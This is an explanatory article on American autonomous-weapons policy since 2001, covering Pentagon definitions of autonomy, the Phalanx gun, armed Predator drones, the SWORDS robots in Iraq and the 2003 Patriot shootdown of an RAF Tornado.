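# Autonomous weapons and the fear of Skynet in American defence planning since 2001

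## What is an autonomous weapon, and which weapons were already automatic before 2001?

The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets with no more input from an operator. In the United States, the argument over such weapons grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the military armed its drones, sent robots with guns to Iraq and published plans that would give machines more of the decision to fire. Critics, journalists and some generals called what this might lead to "Skynet", after the fictional American defence network in the Terminator films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

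Machines were selecting targets before that argument began. A ship's gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself went into production in 1978, and in the 1980s pilots were firing missiles that located their targets after launch. Whether these count as autonomous weapons depends on the details of how the term is defined.

### Nobody aboard is not the same as nobody deciding

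An unmanned system is a vehicle or aircraft with no person aboard, whether someone steers it from afar or its own software does. Remote operation is narrower. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, uses "remotely operated platform" only for one that an operator actively controls without being physically on it. The policy reissued a 2012 directive under the same number, 3000.09. Autonomy in weapons concerns who or what picks the target, which does not depend on whether anyone is aboard. For example, a warship with hundreds of sailors can carry a gun that selects its own targets, while an aircraft with nobody in it may depend on people for every shot.

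The Predator, the drone that the United States used for missile strikes after 2001, relies on people, not software, to select its targets. Its crew sit at a ground station, sometimes on another continent, and watch video from the aircraft's camera. They choose what to attack from the video, within their commanders' orders, and release the missile. A crew member then keeps a laser on the target while the missile flies towards the reflected light. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives laser-guided munitions as an example, so it does not cover the Predator's missile.

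Bareis and Bächle write in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that drones are technically remote-controlled robots that can do some subtasks, such as surveillance, on their own. They suggest that people keep confusing drones with autonomous weapons because the armed drone made it possible to imagine a machine that decides by itself to kill, and became a symbol of that future while still being remote-controlled.

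Most drones still need human operators. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that a single small attack drone in Ukraine usually requires a team of three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. If jamming or terrain cuts the radio link, most such drones crash or drift off course. This dependence on operators and a radio link is a large part of the military case for autonomy.

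### The Pentagon's categories

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in targeting, regardless of what they are made of or where they are placed. Autonomous weapon systems, as defined at the start, include operator-supervised systems, which let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". These still count as autonomous weapons because they can engage targets without waiting for an operator's approval.

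A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may itself find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself through the last stretch of flight. The operator only has to decide which target or group to engage.

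The classification therefore depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A type of target, such as a single model of tank, does not qualify. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator sends it against a particular group of tanks, but autonomous if the operator sends it against any tank of a given model.

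The line is not always clear. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. Tan finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. He also thinks it uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law of war.

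Most people outside the Pentagon instead speak of a human in, on or out of "the loop". These terms correspond roughly to the Pentagon's as follows.

| Pentagon category | Who or what selects the target | The person's part | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Must approve each attack | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches and can stop it | On the loop |
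| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Cannot intervene in time | Out of the loop |

Writers often call the last group "fully autonomous", as does *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), an article in WJLTA, a University of Washington law journal. The directive's glossary has no entry for the term. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, complains in an interview that Schneider published as *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what people mean by it.

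The phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 applies it to systems "in which a human initiates actions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which takes the wording from a Bloomberg report. On its face, this is a weaker condition than approving each attack, since a sailor could meet it by switching a gun to automatic.

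Other governments have defined autonomy differently. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", with individual actions that might not be predictable. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, says this implies a degree of self-awareness that borders on general artificial intelligence, and prefers the Pentagon's definition as more realistic. Skynet would meet the British definition, but no weapon in 2001 came close to doing so. A naval gun from the 1970s meets the American one, so whether autonomous weapons exist depends on the definition used.

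The American definition is also under pressure to change. Bondar and Mande report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, because they think readers still picture only the drone or the missile.

### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, mounted on warships to shoot down missiles and aircraft that have got past every other defence. The Navy tested it aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, according to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, and production began the next year with orders for 23 American systems and 14 foreign ones.

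The ship's officers first decide that the situation calls for the gun, and an operator switches it to automatic. Horowitz's typical case is an attack by too many missiles for the crew to deal with one at a time. The system then carries out the rest of the sequence itself. The radar searches and detects an object, and the computer evaluates whether it is a threat, acquires it and tracks it. The gun fires, and the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. Older ship defences split these jobs among separate systems, so nobody could automate the whole sequence with one switch.

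In automatic mode, Phalanx's computer picks the particular missile to shoot at, after the crew have set the time, the place and the kind of target. Under the Pentagon's definition this is target selection, and because an operator can watch and stop the gun, Phalanx in this mode fits the operator-supervised class. Horowitz describes systems of this sort as "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI", meaning that programmers wrote the rules in advance and the same radar picture should produce the same response.

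Operators have little time to intervene once these weapons detect a threat. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy, describes them as a last protection when a threat is seconds from impact, with automated responses that "exceed human reaction times". A missile at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds. An operator can turn the gun off before an attack or after a first mistake, but can hardly do so between detection and the first burst. In any single engagement, then, a sailor who is nominally "on the loop" is close to being out of the loop. Human control lies mainly in deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic and how long to leave it there.

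Phalanx can also run with more human involvement. A later version, Block 1B, has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to RTX's *Last line of defense*. This version can also engage helicopters and fast boats, and the visual check makes sense for these because, unlike an anti-ship missile, they may be harmless. The Pentagon's categories therefore describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself, because an operator can move Phalanx from one category to another by changing a setting.

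### The missile that finds its radar

An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals that an enemy radar gives off. Horowitz calls it "radar-guided", which is a little confusing because Phalanx, the ship gun, uses its own radar, while this missile follows the enemy's. Unlike Phalanx, which selects its targets after people activate it, the missile has to find a target that a person has already selected.

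A pilot believes that there is an enemy radar in an area and that it is a legitimate target, and launches a missile. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and dives at it. In Horowitz's account, no human supervises or controls the missile after launch. If the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school or hospital, nobody can call the missile back.

Horowitz classes the missile as semi-autonomous, although in ordinary speech that sounds like a human out of the loop. His view fits the directive, under which the Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" weapons and munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The human choice therefore depends on the crew arranging the shot so that the missile should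 find nothing else, which nothing in the missile guarantees. If a second radar starts transmitting in the same area, the seeker may well go for that one.

This makes the classification depend on what the crew know and intend. If they fire the same missile into an area with no known radar, hoping that one will come on, they have chosen a type of target rather than a specific target group. Israel's Harpy, a one-way drone of the 1990s that also attacks radars, can search this way, circling for up to two and a half hours after launch. Crews commonly program it with specific and finite objectives, but WJLTA places it somewhere between the upper tiers of autonomy because so much remains undecided when it takes off. *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, does not count loitering weapons as autonomous if a person has designated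 the target beforehand. A Harpy that patrols for whatever radar appears would not qualify for that exception.

Horowitz says that roughly 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He has a stake in this claim, because it makes the Pentagon seem to be managing a familiar technology, and the total depends on the Pentagon's broad definition. Still, it is hard to dispute that by 2001 navies had trusted machines to select targets for two decades, though only in narrow circumstances. The targets were mostly objects rather than people, and the machines could recognize them by their fast approach or radio signals.

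### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of the law of war come up in nearly every dispute about these weapons. The first, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The rule is easy to apply when a Phalanx faces an anti-ship missile, because nothing civilian flies at a warship that way. It is far harder to apply to people on the ground, because a fighter may wear no uniform, a farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target.

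Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An enemy air-defence radar on a hospital roof is a military object, so an attack on it can pass the test of distinction, but the attackers must still weigh the expected harm to the patients below against the advantage of destroying the radar. There is no formula for this. An anti-radar missile's seeker detects the radar's signal but has no information about the building, so the pilot and planners must make the judgment before launch, using what they know at the time. A Predator crew can keep watching until they release the missile, and can hold fire if a family comes into view.

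Neither rule sets how much of an attack a machine may carry out. The directive puts the legal duty on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. Horowitz similarly argues that the law generally requires human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-seeking missile or an autonomous system.

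## What did American planners want robotic weapons to do?

American planners mostly wanted aircraft and vehicles that could do dangerous or tedious work with nobody aboard. Between 2000 and 2012 Congress and the Pentagon issued a series of goals and plans for unmanned systems, whose requirements mostly concerned moving, watching and staying in the air. Two documents dealt directly with machines that would fire on their own. In 2006 a Navy engineer proposed letting such machines attack only weapons, and in 2009 the Air Force planned for them but left the question of lethal authority for political and military leaders to settle later.

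### A third of the force

Section 220 of the U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* set the goal of making a third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Deep-strike aircraft attack targets far behind enemy lines. Lawmakers passed the act in October 2000, almost a year before the attacks of 11 September, and the committee behind the goals added $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

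Lawmakers wrote that the aim was to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". They wanted machines that people would operate from a distance, not ones that would choose their own targets.

The armed forces missed both goals. In 2010 all of America's long-range bombers still had crews on board. The drones that carried missiles, the Predator and the larger Reaper, hardly counted as a deep-strike force, because they were slow and operated where the enemy had almost no air defences. In 2015 the Army had small robots for bomb disposal but no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service.

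### The Army's robots and a study with a memorable title

The Army's best chance of meeting the ground goal was Future Combat Systems, a programme to replace much of its armoured force with a network of crewed vehicles, robots and sensors. An early 2005 Los Angeles Times article, *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, describes one of the planned robots, the MULE, as a 2.5-ton vehicle with six wheels and a motor in each hub to help it survive damage. Many of the programme's vehicles were to cross rough ground and avoid obstacles on their own, and they might also alert their operators to possible enemies nearby.

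Jim Lowrie, whose company was developing robotics for the military, doubted that anyone would let robots fire on their own. He told the newspaper that a person would distinguish friend from foe "for the foreseeable future" because this was hard for a machine to do. As a contractor, Lowrie was not stating official policy, and his technical reason gives little idea of what the Army would have wanted if the software had improved.

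The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, objected chiefly to its crewed vehicles, whose light armour looked like a poor choice after years of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Although he was not rejecting robots, the Army lost the programme most likely to produce them in large numbers.

In 2003 the Joint Forces Command, which worked on how the services would fight together, produced a study called *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human out of the Loop*. The study is hard to find. By 2014 the command had closed, and a librarian at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) searched the Pentagon's technical archive without finding a copy. The title alone is weak evidence of a plan for machines that kill without permission, since "the loop" could refer to steering a vehicle or reading its video as well as to firing its weapon.

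### The roadmap of 2007

In December 2007 the Pentagon merged its separate plans for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels into the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap*. The roadmap covered the 25 years to 2032 and was meant to guide which systems got money first. Dyke Weatherington, deputy director of the Pentagon's task force on unmanned aircraft, presented it to reporters as a guide to developing and buying the technology (Gilmore, 2007, *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*).

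Michael Sirak reported in Defense Daily that the commanders of American forces around the world had ranked their needs, and that some form of reconnaissance came first among those that unmanned systems could meet. They particularly wanted to watch an area without being noticed. Reconnaissance does not require a weapon, let alone one that selects its own targets. The ranking suggests that commanders felt other shortages more keenly than a lack of autonomous weapons, though it does not prove that nobody in the Pentagon wanted autonomous attack.

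### The Air Force plan for 2047

The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) went much further. Its planners wanted a family of unmanned aircraft, some smaller than a bird and others as large as a tanker, that could eventually take on most of the service's missions, and they divided the work into stages by fiscal year. The Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff approved the plan on 23 June 2009, according to the service's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009).

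| Fiscal years | What the Air Force meant to introduce |
|---|---|
| 2009–10 | One pilot, with four sensor operators, controlling up to four aircraft in uneventful flight; automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper |
| 2010–15 | Standard connections between aircraft, control stations and payloads, so that companies could improve each part separately |
| 2015–25 | Flight alongside civil aircraft, formations of crewed and unmanned aircraft, and automated analysis of video |
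| 2025–47 | Automatic refuelling, maintenance and target engagement; swarms |

The argument for the last stage starts from what American officers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes the loop faster can act before the other understands what is happening. The planners expected machines to complete it in micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. People would then increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring how the machines carried out certain decisions.

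The planners wrote that letting a machine make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". Leaders would have to decide whether machines should have this power, when and within what limits they could use it, and who would answer for mistakes. The planners wanted these questions discussed soon, so that the technology would not develop without guidance. They gave nuclear strike as an example of where the technology might be ready before the safeguards were.

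If leaders agreed, commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type or phase of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. People could override the machine at any moment. This is difficult to reconcile with the machine's speed, because someone watching a screen needs at least a second or so to notice a mistake, and a machine that decides in microseconds would have fired by then. The supervisor could stop the next attack, as a sailor can with the Phalanx gun, but probably not the one in progress.

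Nextgov's *U.S. Air Force envisions drone that makes attack decisions by itself* (2009) reported that by 2047 drones could decide whether to use lethal weapons "without human intervention". The short item described the capability fairly but left out the condition about leaders. The Air Force had scheduled the engineering but set no firmer deadline for the ethical questions than "the near term".

The planners also admitted that the software had far to go. Target recognition in 2009 usually meant matching sensor readings against a template of the expected object, which became slower and harder as the number of target types grew. Much of target recognition dealt with military equipment, and the planners expected enemies to find ways to evade it. They concluded that autonomous targeting systems would have to learn. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014.

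### Which reasons call for a machine that selects targets?

Planners gave several reasons for unmanned weapons, and most of them support remote control at least as well as autonomy. The plainest example is avoiding casualties. Officials who promoted SWORDS, the gun-carrying robot that the Army was preparing for Iraq in 2005, liked to point out that nobody has to write a letter home when a robot is destroyed. But distance is what protects the operator, so a drone crew thousands of miles away is equally safe whether the crew or the software picks the target.

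Planners also wanted endurance. In the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, Lieutenant General David Deptula, then head of Air Force intelligence, explained that unmanned aircraft can stay over large areas for long periods, when a person on board would be a limitation. Remote crews can change shifts while the aircraft stays up, but longer flights need more crews, which costs more money.

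Removing the pilot does not necessarily save much money. The aircraft no longer needs an ejection seat or cockpit displays, but it does need reliable links to the ground. Hoffman, an Air Force official, said in 2005 that the cost of these links cancelled out the savings on aircraft large enough to hold a person, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*. The links for smaller drones were cheaper. The U.S. Air Force's flight plan put the commercial satellite bill for 50 Predator and Reaper patrols at roughly $25 million a year.

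The larger savings would come from having fewer people on the ground. The Air Force expected that letting one pilot handle several aircraft would cut the operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent. The software would only have to fly the aircraft, since the pilot could still take over for an attack. Cost becomes an argument for automatic target selection only if commanders want many aircraft to attack at once and have too few people to examine each target.

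Jamming is a better argument for autonomy, because an enemy who blocks the radio link makes remote control impossible. Even then, an aircraft can fly home without selecting a target. It can also bomb a bridge that a planner chose before take-off, which makes it semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's terms. It has to select a target itself only if nobody had identified the target before the link failed. The Air Force planners also wanted to keep crewed aircraft, so that the service could still threaten strategic targets if it lost its links or lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

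The strongest reason is speed. Navies had accepted since the 1970s that a person cannot pick out and shoot down each incoming missile in time. The Air Force extended this thinking to future air warfare, arguing that adversaries were pursuing automation too. If they succeed, a slower American aircraft may well lose. But the service classified its assessment of those threats, so outsiders cannot tell how soon it expected to meet one. The argument also has little bearing on much of the work drones were doing in 2009, because a crew that has followed a car for six hours gains almost nothing from deciding in a microsecond.

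### Canning's proposal: machines attack weapons

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 slide presentation, John Canning tried to describe a kind of autonomous attack that lawyers and politicians could accept. Canning was a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. To avoid killing someone by accident, the military kept an operator in charge of each weapon release, which in effect "welded" one person to every armed machine. Canning thought this would make large fleets too expensive and hurt their performance.

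Canning proposed that machines find and destroy weapons automatically, while human operators would decide whether to attack people and do so by remote control. An operator could switch between the two modes. Before destroying a weapon, the machine could tell its owner to abandon it, or drive him away with a non-lethal device such as Active Denial, which heats the skin with a beam of radio waves. Canning compared this to attacking an archer's bow or arrow instead of the archer.

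He argued that the military already had weapons of this kind, including Phalanx and CAPTOR, a sea mine that launched a torpedo at any submarine it heard but ignored surface ships. He also observed that anti-tank mines had provoked much less international opposition than anti-personnel mines, although he thought this was mainly because anti-personnel mines stay lethal to civilians for years.

These precedents are less helpful on land. A submarine is a large military object that no civilian is likely to have, whereas a rifle in use has somebody holding it. Canning accepted that an enemy who kept using his weapon would die, though he could save himself by dropping it. Under his scheme, a machine could therefore kill a man without any person having decided to attack him, as long as it was aiming at his gun. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) described the machines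 in its subheading as having "to ask before snuffing humans", but in this case they would not have to ask an operator.

Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that in many situations attackers could lawfully target an armed person, the gun or both, and that legally there was no difference. This helps to show that attacking the gun can be lawful, but it also undercuts Canning's proposal. If the gun and its holder are legally alike, aiming at the gun does not remove the need to judge whether the holder is a lawful target, and detecting a rifle is not enough to judge that. The proposal works much better for a rocket launcher in a field with nobody near it.

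Some of Canning's technical requirements make the problem worse. He wanted the machines to shoot faster than a human and to act before the enemy could react, which would leave a frightened person little time to understand and obey a warning. He also proposed that a machine under fire should destroy the source, since the enemy had already shown hostile intent, but the source of rifle fire would normally include a person.

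Canning worried that an enemy might trick the machines into killing the wrong people, and he thought political support could then vanish almost at once. He wanted the machines to record their sensor data before and during every engagement, as police cars film traffic stops. The recordings might show who was to blame for a wrongful death, but they would not prevent it.

### The Defense Science Board in 2012

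The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the defence secretary independent advice, later decided that the military was using too little autonomy. Officials had asked the board to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively. They had also asked it to look at reducing the cost of weapon systems and the number of people near the front, according to *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a briefing by the task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012).

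The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) gives mostly routine examples of proven technology that the services had neglected, none of which involves choosing a target: automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points, route planning, and returning to base after losing contact. The Board blamed this neglect on poor design, badly coordinated research and the rush to get systems to Iraq and Afghanistan, where troops often first learned to use them in combat. Operators also did not trust the machines to work as intended. The Board had some sympathy with them, describing many existing designs as brittle and linking new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire.

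The Board was less sympathetic to the popular image of computers acting without control, which it thought was putting off some military leaders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) relayed this reassurance with a joke that the Board was "not calling for the immediate development of Skynet at this time".

The Board's most useful advice was to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". The Air Force had drawn a path to full autonomy that treated each aircraft as being at a single level until it moved up to the next. The Board objected that one system can be at several levels at once. An aircraft may fly itself while a person makes every decision about its weapons. The Board therefore wanted designers to decide, for each function and each phase of a mission, what the computer does and what the person does. The Pentagon could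 then automate nearly everything about a drone except the choice of target.

The Board did not treat that choice as a special case when it assured readers that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That phrase is broad enough to cover both a sailor who switches on a Phalanx gun and a commander who launches a swarm and learns afterwards what it hit. A few months later, in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon took up the policy question of how much human judgment a lethal attack requires.

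## What did the United States send to war, and where did control fail?

The United States sent thousands of unmanned machines to its wars after 2001. Most carried no weapon, and people aimed and fired the weapons on the rest. The clearest failure of control involved an older and more automatic system, the Patriot air-defence missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft they had mistaken for enemy missiles, killing three airmen.

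### The Predator gets a missile

The American military had tried arming drones long before the Predator. In December 1971 the Air Force launched a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee, a jet drone, but it lost interest as the Vietnam War wound down, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. The Navy had a drone helicopter called DASH that carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but never used them in combat and cancelled the programme in 1971. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) records that in 1996 the House Armed Services Committee backed a bill ordering the Pentagon to arm the Predator, and that the Pentagon opposed it.

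The Predator began as a scout over Bosnia in 1995. According to Whittle (2011), in April 1999 the Air Force gave one of its offices three weeks to fit the aircraft with a laser designator, so that its crew could mark targets for another aircraft's bombs. By 2000, better communications allowed pilots in the United States to fly Predators 7,000 miles away, while a small team near the war zone handled take-off and landing.

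The hunt for Osama bin Laden gave the Air Force and the CIA a reason to arm the Predator drone. Twice in the autumn of 2000, Predator crews thought they had him on camera in Afghanistan, but the authorities could not organise a strike in time. A missile on the Predator would remove most of that delay. General John Jumper, who led the Air Force's combat command, pushed for two Hellfires, missiles designed for helicopters. On 21 February 2001 a Predator hit a tank with one in a test at Nellis Air Force Base, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *On This Day in History*.

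A Predator first fired in combat on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* describes how the CIA's aircraft missed a likely chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The Air Force general running the air campaign was furious and prepared to threaten to call off the whole operation unless he got control of the CIA's drone. The dispute over control that night was about which people could give the order, and the two organisations were still arguing about the strike 14 years later.

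In 2007, according to U.S. Air Forces Central, the larger Reaper carried out a strike in Afghanistan to support friendly troops under fire. A controller directing air support for the troops passed the target data to a pilot and a sensor operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and the pilot released two 500-pound laser-guided bombs. As with the Predator, people chose the target and released the weapon. People can still choose the wrong target if they misread a video feed.

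### A fleet made up mostly of small cameras

The Pentagon had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and nearly 7,500 in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its spending on them rose from $284 million in the 2000 budget year to $3.3 billion in 2010. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee put the fleet at more than 7,500, a third of all military aircraft. The Congressional Research Service put the share nearer two-fifths, so they must have counted crewed aircraft differently.

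Most of the aircraft in these totals were small scouts, not armed drones. More than 5,300 were Ravens, which soldiers launch by hand to look over the next hill, and about 900 were the even smaller Wasp. The Air Force had 161 Predators and 54 Reapers, about 3 per cent of the total. The fleet had reached the one-third share that Congress set as a goal in 2000, but mostly with small scouts instead of deep-strike aircraft.

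When crews lost control of a drone, it usually crashed. In 2005 the Predator had 20 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with about 4 for the F-16 fighter. By 2009 the Predator's rate had fallen to 7.5, which Air Force officers said was similar to the F-16's at the same age. Investigators attributed most drone accidents to human error.

### Three robots behind sandbags

In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Army eventually sent three, in the summer of 2007.

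SWORDS was a Talon, a small tracked robot that bomb-disposal teams already used, with a light machine gun on top. A soldier drove it and fired the gun from a control unit, watching through its cameras. Charlie Dean, who managed the project for the manufacturer Foster-Miller, and Michael Zecca, the Army's project officer, presented it at a conference in May 2006. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) includes a slide titled "Gunner in the Loop". Dean and Zecca wanted soldiers to guard the edge of a base with the robot, scout streets with it and send it into buildings before they entered.

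The robot passed most of its tests. It worked in heat and dust and survived a three-foot drop, but radio interference caused problems and the operator sometimes lost the video. Soldiers had trouble lining up the sights and following targets until they had more training, and the screen didn't show the distance to a target.

The Army's development centre also asked for safety changes. The engineers disabled firing on the move, because nothing steadied the gun while the robot drove. They made the operator follow a set sequence to arm and fire, and let the operator know when the radio link was getting worse. They also added a switch to shut the robot down if it went too far away. According to Magnuson's *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, Zecca admitted that the two years of testing had been "a struggle". He still hoped to send as many as 83 robots to Iraq.

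The three robots that arrived barely moved. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders were uneasy about their safety and that soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked why anyone would not "just put it on a tripod". He thought the Army was stuck because it needed more than three robots to train with before it could work out tactics.

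*Pandora's Box*, by an Army officer (Shay, 2010), quotes the deputy manager of the military's ground-robot office as saying that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat.

Shay also explains why ground robots protected soldiers less than drones protected pilots. In a city, concrete and steel weaken the radio signal so much that the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. Controlling it by satellite from another continent would add about half a second of delay, during which a robot moving at a slow walking pace travels 18 inches. That delay is tolerable for a drone high above the ground but too long for a robot turning a corner towards a bomb.

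### Did a SWORDS robot aim at American soldiers?

In April 2008 a story spread that US robots sent to Iraq had tried, almost as soon as they arrived, to train their machine guns on the troops around them. The Register reported it in *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008). The claim came from a Popular Mechanics article about a talk by Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems.

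Fahey was quoted as saying something much milder, that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." He also confirmed that no robot had ever fired when it should not have. Popular Mechanics added that the robot had swung in the wrong direction and that the Army had pulled it from the battlefield. The Register then recast that swing as an attempt to aim at American soldiers.

A few days later, Fahey told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend", although she acknowledged three movements nobody had commanded. She attributed one to a loose wire and another to a broken solder joint. In the third, testers left a robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor shut off when it started to overheat, and the robot slid down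 the hill. She said that all three happened before the robot's safety certification in 2006, and that the company had since doubled the wiring and soldering. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* then corrected the site's earlier story of a robot rebellion.

Black had a product to defend, and other accounts do not quite match hers. Magnuson reported that Fahey said the turret had moved without a command. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the robot's chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for Army officers shortly before the deployment. If so, at least one of these movements probably came after the certification. The accounts differ on which part moved and when, but no witness in them describes a gun pointing at a soldier.

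The design also makes the story less likely. The gun mount that Dean and Zecca described in 2006 could turn only 30 degrees to either side, so the gun could not have pointed at people behind the robot unless the whole vehicle turned. Someone standing in front would still have been in danger if a loose wire made the gun move.

The faults ended the project. "Everybody lost confidence in it", Fahey said, and he warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of the field for 10 to 20 years. The Army authorised 80 more but did not ask for the money to buy them. Nearly a decade later it still had no armed ground robots.

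SWORDS was not unusual in this. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016) followed up 30 systems that P. W. Singer had presented in his 2009 book *Wired for War* as signs of a coming revolution. By 2016 the military was using 13 of them, three were still in development, and 14 had been cancelled or were inactive.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

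The Army was very suspicious of SWORDS, although it never hurt anyone. The Army had more faith in Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's.

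At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. Some documents give the date as 22 March because it was still that day in Britain. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

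The first mistake was classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by how they fly and by whether they answer an identification signal. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many kinds that exist around the world, so the criteria were very broad. The Tornado met them when it started to descend towards its base. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

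The identification check should have caught this. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device that automatically answers radio queries. The Patriot battery sent its encrypted query and got no reply. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's device before take-off and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

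Every coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. Loading it might not have changed the outcome, though, because a device without power would not have answered a query in that code either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home.

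The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation and listed it as one cause of the accident. FlightGlobal (2004) likewise reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". Here the word means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, so there was, in the usual terms, a human in the loop.

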